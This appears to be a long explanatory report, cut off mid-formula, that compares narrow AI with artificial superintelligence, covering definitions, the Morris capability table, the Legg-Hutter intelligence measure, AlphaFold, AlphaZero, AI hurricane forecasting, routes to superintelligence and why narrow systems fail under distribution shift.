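# Narrow AI and Artificial Superintelligence: What Separates Them, and Why Narrow Systems Are Brittle

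## What separates narrow AI from artificial superintelligence?

Narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), is software that performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or recognising speech. The term describes a system's range rather than its quality, so it covers systems that beat every human at their task as well as ones that are barely useful. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical system that would far surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is between the two, with roughly the ability of a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, already handle many kinds of task, but researchers disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. "General model" is a neutral name for such a system.

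The distinction matters in practice because narrow systems often fail on inputs unlike those their developers prepared them for. Whether more breadth or more skill would fix that depends partly on what "narrow AI" and "artificial superintelligence" mean, and the usual definitions require less reliability than one might expect.

### Trained models and training distributions

Most modern AI systems are trained models. A model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To train a model, engineers start with random parameter values, run the model on examples, and measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction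 that reduces the error. After many rounds, engineers usually freeze the parameters.

The training distribution is the range of cases in the training examples and how often each occurs. Suppose a developer trains a road-sign reader on a million photographs, of which only forty show snow. Snow is within the range, but it has almost no influence on the system's parameters. Engineers call a difference between the training cases and the cases met in use a distribution shift. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when inputs depart from the training distribution, often in ways a human would handle easily.

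There are two ways to score a model f, and they can give very different results. Let x be an input, y the right answer, and L the penalty for a wrong output.

- Average-case error = the mean of L(f(x), y), with each case weighted by how often it occurs.
- Worst-case error = the largest value of L(f(x), y) over all permitted cases, however rare.

A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand has an average-case error of 0.1%. Its worst-case error is 100%, because it gets at least one input wrong. Only the average matters for an app that sorts holiday pictures. The worst case matters when a single mistake does serious harm, or when someone else can choose the input. Ordinary training minimises the average error but does not directly optimise for the worst case.

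Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, counts predictable performance on inputs from the training distribution as a real strength of narrow AI. Kriuk points out that regulators in medicine, finance and transport depend on being able to bound a system's error rate. But such a bound applies only to a stated distribution, so it is no longer guaranteed when the distribution changes.

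### Skill and breadth

Narrow AI and superintelligence differ in skill and breadth, which people tend to merge in everyday talk. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Its table, slightly shortened here, has rows for skill (termed "performance") and columns for breadth ("generality").

| Level of skill | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
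|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers inside a computing system, e.g. Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 ratings) |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
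| 4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman: outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Stockfish, a chess engine, are in the bottom row with superintelligence. That row is the scheme's highest level of skill, so the two systems differ from superintelligence only in breadth.

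The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches over most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at some things. The entries for general models are from September 2023 and are badly out of date on what such models can do, but the empty cell is still empty. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

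The table doesn't specify which tasks make up the "wide range" or how many of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because individual humans are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. That is sensible for classification, but it allows a system to earn the highest rating while failing badly at some tasks.

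"Breadth" can mean several things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model performs and whether it copes with data unlike its training data. A system can have one of these without the other. A chess engine that plays soundly from any legal position performs only one task but handles a wide range of inputs, while a general model might attempt a thousand tasks and stumble on odd inputs in every one. The columns of the table measure variety of tasks, so they do not show which system is more brittle.

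### Definitions of superintelligence from 1965 to 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of artificial superintelligence its modern form in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

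In 2005, Ray Kurzweil gave a standard definition of narrow AI as AI that does a particular useful job which used to need a person's intelligence, and does it at least as well as a person can. He expected it to become steadily less narrow as engineers combined methods into larger architectures, until it matched the breadth of human intelligence. Many later writers drop the requirement of human-level skill. This report does too, so it counts a poor spam filter as narrow AI, although Kurzweil's definition would exclude it.

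In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what is probably the most cited definition of superintelligence, a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". He also described a higher level, "strong superintelligence", which would vastly exceed the combined intellectual power of present-day humanity.

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would do the work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only technology available in 2010, because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them. A system that only matched human experts across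 a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI in this scheme.

The comparison has therefore moved from one clever person to an organised field of clever people, which is a much higher standard. A system that narrowly beat the best individual at every cognitive task would fill the empty cell in Morris and colleagues' table but could still fall well short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues use the term.

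None of these definitions requires good performance in the worst case. Good's "all" comes closest, but it covers kinds of activity, not individual inputs. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions. The 2026 version requires consistency through the word "reliably", but a system could win nearly every contest of that kind and still give an absurd answer to a rare or carefully built input. The definitions leave open whether a real superintelligence would do so, which is an empirical and partly theoretical question.

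### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to replace such verbal definitions with mathematics. They surveyed definitions from psychology and condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

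- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the full history of observations, rewards and past actions and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment. Given the same history, it returns the next observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Games, puzzles and jobs all fit this form.
- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
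- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program prints it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
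- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how adapting to different environments can raise an agent's sum. In each round of a game, two coins are tossed and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins land heads 90% of the time, that policy wins only 18% of rounds, while always guessing two would win 81%. An agent that counts heads and changes its guess accordingly does well in both games. Since both games are in E, its sum improves relative to that of an agent that always guesses one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was also unable to adapt to a different game. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would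 be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, so equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers but continues with 58, and we would think anyone who gave that answer had missed the point. Weighting by simplicity gives higher scores to agents that, on average, bet on the simpler pattern.

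*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly to the presumption that a measure of intelligence can be neutral about which abilities are worth having. The score also can't be computed exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a working test from the formula.

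Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, now use the score loosely, to support the idea of a continuum from AGI through ASI to a theoretical ceiling called AIXI. AIXI is an agent defined to achieve the highest possible score, but it is incomputable, so nobody can build it. It is optimal on the weighted average across environments, but it does not earn the highest reward in every one. An agent can therefore have a very high score and still do poorly in particular environments that carry little weight.

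### Narrowness as a matter of who adapts

Kriuk proposes defining narrow AI by who adapts the system when circumstances change. A system is narrow with respect to a setting if, whenever the setting shifts in a way that demands new behaviour, a human has to produce that behaviour by retraining, fine-tuning or rewriting the prompt. Kriuk thinks the usual definition, a system confined to one task, fits language models poorly because they translate, summarise and write code. By Kriuk's test, most general models are narrow, even though people can adjust them to many jobs.

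Kriuk also proposes a measure of the opposite quality, the adaptivity index, defined as (1 − h/h_max) × ρ. Here h is the number of settings a human must choose to deploy the system on a typical task, h_max is that number for a fully hand-tuned specialist, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and a more adaptive system needs 10 and performs 90% as well, the adaptive system's index is (1 − 10/50) × 0.9 = 0.72.

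This definition of narrowness is partly right. Deep Blue had trouble with altered rules because its engineers had to do the adapting, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, among the clear limitations of today's models. But the definition also has odd results. Kriuk describes a self-tuning program that chooses its own step size and method for a certain class of equations and can do nothing else. Within that class it counts as adaptive, although almost anyone would call it narrow. The definition's treatment of prompts is also doubtful. A manager who gives an employee new instructions is acting from outside too, and nobody concludes that the employee has a narrow mind. It seems better to use "narrow" for the range of tasks and to treat self-adaptation as a separate property that a system of any breadth may have or lack.

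Kriuk explains brittleness as the structural result of leaving adaptation to humans. This may account for slow decline, where a system receives weeks of changed data and nobody updates it. It explains failures on a single strange input less well. A self-driving car that misreads one sign has no series of errors to learn from before the damage is done, however well it can adapt.

### Whether intelligence lies on one scale

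Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are successive levels on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Goals and environments vary enormously, and a system can be strong with some and hopeless with others. There is no non-arbitrary way to weight them all into one number, so any formula that gives a system a general intelligence of 3.56 has an equally plausible rival that gives a quite different number. "Human level" is not a fixed marker either, since people have tended to move it whenever a machine reaches it.

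Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some applications and far below human ability in others. Schneider puts chatbots in this group. They are too broad to be narrow AI like a chess program, and too uneven to be AGI in the strict sense, which requires being indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. AI might therefore never pass through a recognisably human stage, and people who wait for that stage as a warning could miss the arrival of superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the three-part scheme.

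The argument is strong against AGI and against any single-number measure of intelligence, such as the Legg-Hutter score, whose weights depend on the choice of reference computer. If system A beats system B at chess but loses at conversation, which one is more intelligent overall depends on how much chess counts. But if A beats B at every task, A is more intelligent under any set of positive weights. Superintelligence, in the strict sense of surpassing humans at everything, meets this condition and so avoids the weighting problem. The phrase "virtually all" brings back some of the problem, because someone must decide which exceptions are trivial. The argument is also fairly weak against the concept of narrow AI, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

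The objection applies most to systems between narrow AI and superintelligence. Present general models are good at some tasks and bad at others, so a user can infer very little from a model's overall rank about how it will do on the next task. This unevenness is also a reason to be wary of assuming that skill in one area brings sound judgement in another.

### The word in politics and in law

Public usage of these terms is looser. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump proposed renaming frontier AI (the most advanced existing systems) "super intelligence" in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI developers favour definitions of "intelligence" that suit benchmarking or sales.

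At least two proposals in the US Congress define artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. Under the bill, artificial superintelligence must have, or be easily modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it may be able to modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

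A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, also defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans, but across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system of any breadth would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), paraphrases the standard as exceeding human cognitive ability, which is stricter than the summary's wording.

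Because of the words "match or exceed", a system that only equalled people across most tasks would meet the performance test in both proposals, though Bostrom and Google DeepMind's researchers would call it AGI. With "a broad range" in place of "most", an existing general model might arguably meet the test already. The Sanders-Casar ban would therefore cover systems well below what researchers call superintelligence, though Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

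## What can each class do?

Narrow AI systems mostly do jobs that people could already score, so their abilities have been measured. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only argue about its abilities from the properties of computers and trends in existing systems. Today's general models fall between the two, with some extraordinary measured results that are hard to extrapolate from.

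### Three narrow systems

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the chain's sequence as input and searches databases for related sequences in other species. Positions that tend to mutate together are probably neighbours in the folded protein, and a neural network learns to use such hints. AlphaFold then outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the protein's atoms, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

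*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a system trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures from laboratory experiments, and on about 350,000 confident predictions by an earlier version of the network. In 2020 AlphaFold entered a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, given only the proteins' sequences. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. No human can predict a structure by inspecting the sequence, so the practical comparison is with laboratory methods, which can take months or years for one protein.

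AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learns board games without any human games to copy. Its input is the position on the board. A neural network outputs p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search procedure uses these numbers to choose which continuations to examine, and its conclusions are usually better than the network's first guess. The system begins with random moves and plays millions of games against itself. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, leaving out a small term that discourages large parameters:

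(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over every legal move a

- z is the actual result of the game.
- π(a) is the share of the search effort that went to move a.

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win, and the second shrinks as the network's first guess gets closer to the result of the search. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network a better target.

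*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (David Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes a single algorithm that learned all three games, with a separate network trained for each. The chess network trained for nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human, it won 155 and lost 6 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Because each network was trained for only one game, every finished player was narrow even though the method was not.

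Google DeepMind forecasts hurricanes with a somewhat broader model. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report, that the company uses its everyday weather model and has no separate one for hurricanes. Traditional "dynamical" models use supercomputers to solve the equations of fluid motion and heat. DeepMind's model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. It takes the recent state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Washenko's *Google open-sources an AI model* (2026) reports that this produces a 15-day forecast of a storm's track and intensity. The model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each cyclone.

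When DeepMind introduced its cyclone forecasts in 2025, it said the model had been trained on a reconstruction of decades of worldwide weather and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The reconstruction uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations, so the older methods helped produce the data that the newer one learned from. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center made the same point to AFP.

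Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's model gives an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) found that the model forecast location better than the leading European physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones from human experts at the Hurricane Center. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as theirs.

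Before Hurricane Isaias reached the United States in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

Forecast users care about more than average error. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any source, but its early forecasts changed erratically from one run to the next. Lowry explains that human forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency, because officials may order large evacuations based on a forecast. Brown says specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track probability does not reflect.

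### What specialization buys

The most obvious gain is efficiency. Chalumeau and Renard note that AI weather models beat the leading physics-based systems on average with a fraction of the computation. Further specialization may also help. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) describes a model built only for tropical cyclones that used much less computation than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, and had lower errors on 12-hour tracks and on intensity. The comparison covered storms from 2020 and did not include DeepMind's newer model, so it doesn't show whether a cyclone specialist would outperform that one.

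A narrow system also has a fixed interface. AlphaZero can output only a legal move, and a hurricane model outputs positions and wind speeds at set times. Other software can use these results without interpreting them. The Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine several models into one forecast. The most successful of these for intensity in 2026, HCCA, corrects for each model's known biases. This works because every model outputs the same quantities in the same form.

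A known range of inputs and outputs also makes error rates measurable. If a system has a true error rate p and a tester draws n cases at random from the range where people will use it, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so a tester who sees no errors in 3,000 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Nobody can do the same for "anything a user might ask", because there is no agreed range to draw from. The Hurricane Center can also score its forecasts within days by comparing them with the path each storm took.

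### General models in late 2026

General models have now produced results that no human had managed, and Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Genewein and colleagues list these as "candidate" refutations, but OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Another system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

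According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

All three results come with proofs that a computer can check, usually written in the language Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An unreliable system can therefore produce completely reliable mathematics, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. Even if 999 attempts in a thousand contain a mistake, the checker rejects them and accepts the one correct proof. Few tasks outside mathematics and parts of programming can be checked this strictly.

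The evaluation group METR (2026) tracks models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

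That is fast progress, but the standard for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use is still far off on this scale. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours, over seven million times the longest horizon. Closing that gap would take about 23 doublings, or roughly seven years at the current rate. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a research field's output is not one long task and succeeding half the time is not "reliably" outperforming anyone. Excelling at proofs also does not make a model superhuman in general, because Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches across most tasks.

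### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow as computers improve. The table separates what existing systems already show from the argument's further claims.

| Advantage | Already true of existing systems | Argued for future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models take in several books in seconds | Much faster interaction with the world, given suitable sensors and machinery |
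| Processing speed | Extra computation while answering often improves the answer | Thinking that engineers can speed up far beyond a brain's pace |
| Memory | Models memorise large parts of the internet | Working memory dramatically larger than a human's |
| Independence from hardware | The same program runs on different computers | A mind that moves between machines, or spreads across them, while running |
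| Exact copying | Engineers copy, pause and restart models at will | Copies that carry a lifetime of experience, in whatever numbers a job requires |
| Shared learning | Machines training one model pool their parameter updates | Collectives in which every member learns from each member's experience |

The facts on the left are secure, and human brains have no equivalent of exact copying. It is less clear whether these advantages add up to better judgement. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to work out what matters. A machine with a fast connection may not have to do this and so may never learn to, although training on human writing seems to transfer at least some of our abstractions.

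### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Scaling means using larger models, more data and more computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". After ten years, effective compute would be ten billion times larger, enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI systems for every copy running now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They find it hard to deny that billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, even if no single one were above human level. However, this growth may not last. Developers may run short of high-quality text this decade, and replacing it with model-generated material has sometimes made later models worse.

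A change of paradigm would replace something basic, such as the network architecture or the training method. One reason to think this necessary is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. The proofs of 2026 are some evidence that models do more than repeat what people have written. But the proofs answered questions people had already posed, using concepts people had already defined, so they don't test the barrier directly.

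Superintelligence could also emerge from a group of AGI agents that divide up work as a company does. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, but an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes project are an early sign that large groups can be useful. However, human groups also benefit from the diversity of their members, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working as a group.

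The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AlphaZero's training loop is a small example, because each version generated the data that improved the next. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But at tenfold growth a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

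The harder problem for this route is evaluation. AlphaZero could improve without human help because the rules of chess determine who won. Nobody has an equally quick and dependable test of whether a new AI system is more intelligent in general, especially once it is better than the people judging it. Without such a test, the loop could stall or improve the score while making the system worse.

### Many narrow services in place of one mind

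In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligent ability requires a general agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services would develop new ones. If none could plan a rail timetable, for example, the development services would build and test one that could, under human direction. Over time the collection would come to perform, at a superintelligent level, nearly every task people want done, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

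In Drexler's proposal, the development process learns and the finished service only performs tasks. We tend to assume that a machine must do both because a person does. AlphaZero fits the proposal quite well, since one general method produced three systems that each play a single game.

A common objection is that combining services is a general skill. Alan Bundy raised it before Drexler's report appeared, in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in Communications of the ACM. Bundy considers a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right narrow system, and notes that researchers generally think it inadequate because people routinely combine several mental processes on one problem. Suppose a government wants to halve the time between an outbreak and a vaccine. Something has to break this goal into tasks, detect that the trial design and the factory plan are based on different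 doses, and decide what to do when no existing service fits. A system that could do this for any goal would be general by most definitions.

The objection seems right about ability, but it does not refute Drexler's main claim that superintelligent services do not require a superintelligent agent. A narrow system can combine services that share a format, as the Hurricane Center's consensus aids do. Combining services across unrelated fields requires either people, which limits speed, or a general system. But that general system could still work on one request at a time and have no lasting goals.

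### Physical and computational limits

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, however it came about. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Building things takes time and materials. Experiments on weather, organisms or societies often have to run at the speed of the real world, because no simulation is precise enough to replace them. Measurements have finite precision, so a predictor's data would lack some of the information it needs.

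Mathematics also sets limits. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and no amount of intelligence will get around it. Other problems are solvable in principle but seem to need impractical amounts of computation in the worst case, although approximate methods often do well on the cases that come up. Researchers had presumed one such limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, without proof, and the machine-checked proof that Fortnow describes refuted it.

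These limits are real, but they are little help in judging whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the limits give no easy answer on curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this as a reason to redesign testing, for instance by removing barriers to trials in simulation, rather than as proof that little will change.

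*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives historical support. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners rearranged their buildings and work around production lines. The essay also compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop of practice and better data, but the loop took hours for AlphaZero and over two decades for cars, because each round on real roads had to be safe.

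Hurricane forecasting is a partial counterexample. The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and by 2026 its consensus aids included DeepMind's model. The Center already had a way to use a new model's output and a routine for scoring it, so it could add a narrow system without much reorganisation. A hospital that handed part of its work to a general model would have neither.

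Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If that gap persists, institutions will have good reason to move slowly, since they can't easily tell when open-ended work is sound.

The argument is weaker for effects that need nobody's permission. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results includes an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches. Flaws of this kind let a user gain powers they should not have. An attacker with a similar tool could act without waiting for a regulator or redesigning a factory, but the people installing the patches might well have to wait for their own organisations. Kapoor and colleagues' view is compatible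 with this, and they call society's resilience to such harms the most neglected part of its defences.

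## Why do narrow systems fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it. A good score shows that the model can handle more data of the same kind, but it shows much less about how the model will do at another hospital or with another camera.

### What training guarantees

Suppose a developer has n labelled examples. The average error that training minimises is then:

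Training error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n examples

Training error is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the n training examples, so each example has weight 1/n. For the road-sign reader, misreading all 40 snowy photographs would raise the average error by only 0.004 percentage points. A kind of input that never appears in the examples has no weight. Two models that agree on every example have the same training error, even if they give opposite answers everywhere else.

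A model could reach a low training error by memorising its examples, which is why developers also measure its error on test cases it has never seen. If each test case counts as right or wrong, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading this measurement can be:

Probability that the measured error is off by ε or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 of them, the chance of being off by two percentage points or more is at most 0.07%. Opinion polls work for the same reason. But the test cases must be independent draws from the distribution the model will meet in use. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when a model moves from one setting to another, so the standard guarantee fails too. More test cases from the old setting don't help, just as interviewing another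 thousand people in Leeds makes a poll more precise for Leeds but doesn't show how Bristol will vote.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Researchers usually classify shifts by what changes. Let P(x) be how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is the right one, and P(y | x) the probability of an answer given the input.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. People use a plant-identification app at dusk, although its developers trained it on daylight photographs. An oak at dusk is still an oak.
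- **Label shift:** P(y) changes, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Flu is more common in January than in July, while its symptoms are the same in both months.
- **Concept drift:** P(y | x) changes. A program estimates house prices from floor area and address, and then the market rises. The houses are the same, but the right answers are different.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives changes in lighting and patient population as typical examples of covariate shift. Covariate shift does harm in practice because a model learns the relation between inputs and answers well only where it had plenty of examples. It would not harm a model that had learned the correct answer for every possible input.

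Label shift can do damage even when the model recognises each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a detector flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic where one patient in ten is ill adopts it first. Then a health service uses it to screen the public, among whom one person in a hundred is ill.

| Per 10,000 people | Clinic: one in ten ill | Screening: one in a hundred ill |
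|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all results that are right | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Overall accuracy rises slightly, because the detector classifies healthy people more accurately and there are now more of them. A manager who tracked only accuracy would think the move had gone well, even though five in six alarms were now false.

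This kind of shift is fairly easy to correct if someone knows the new rate of illness. The odds of being ill before the test fall by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds that an alarm is right fall by the same factor, from 2:1 to 2:11, a probability of 15%. A developer can adjust a model's reported probabilities in the same way without retraining it. This adjustment can't correct concept drift, which requires somebody to collect new right answers. Real shifts also tend to mix the three kinds. People who come to a specialist clinic are probably sicker than those found through screening, so the detector's sensitivity would probably change too.

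### A bound on error in the new setting

Learning theorists have tried to replace the lost guarantee with a weaker one that covers a change of setting. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

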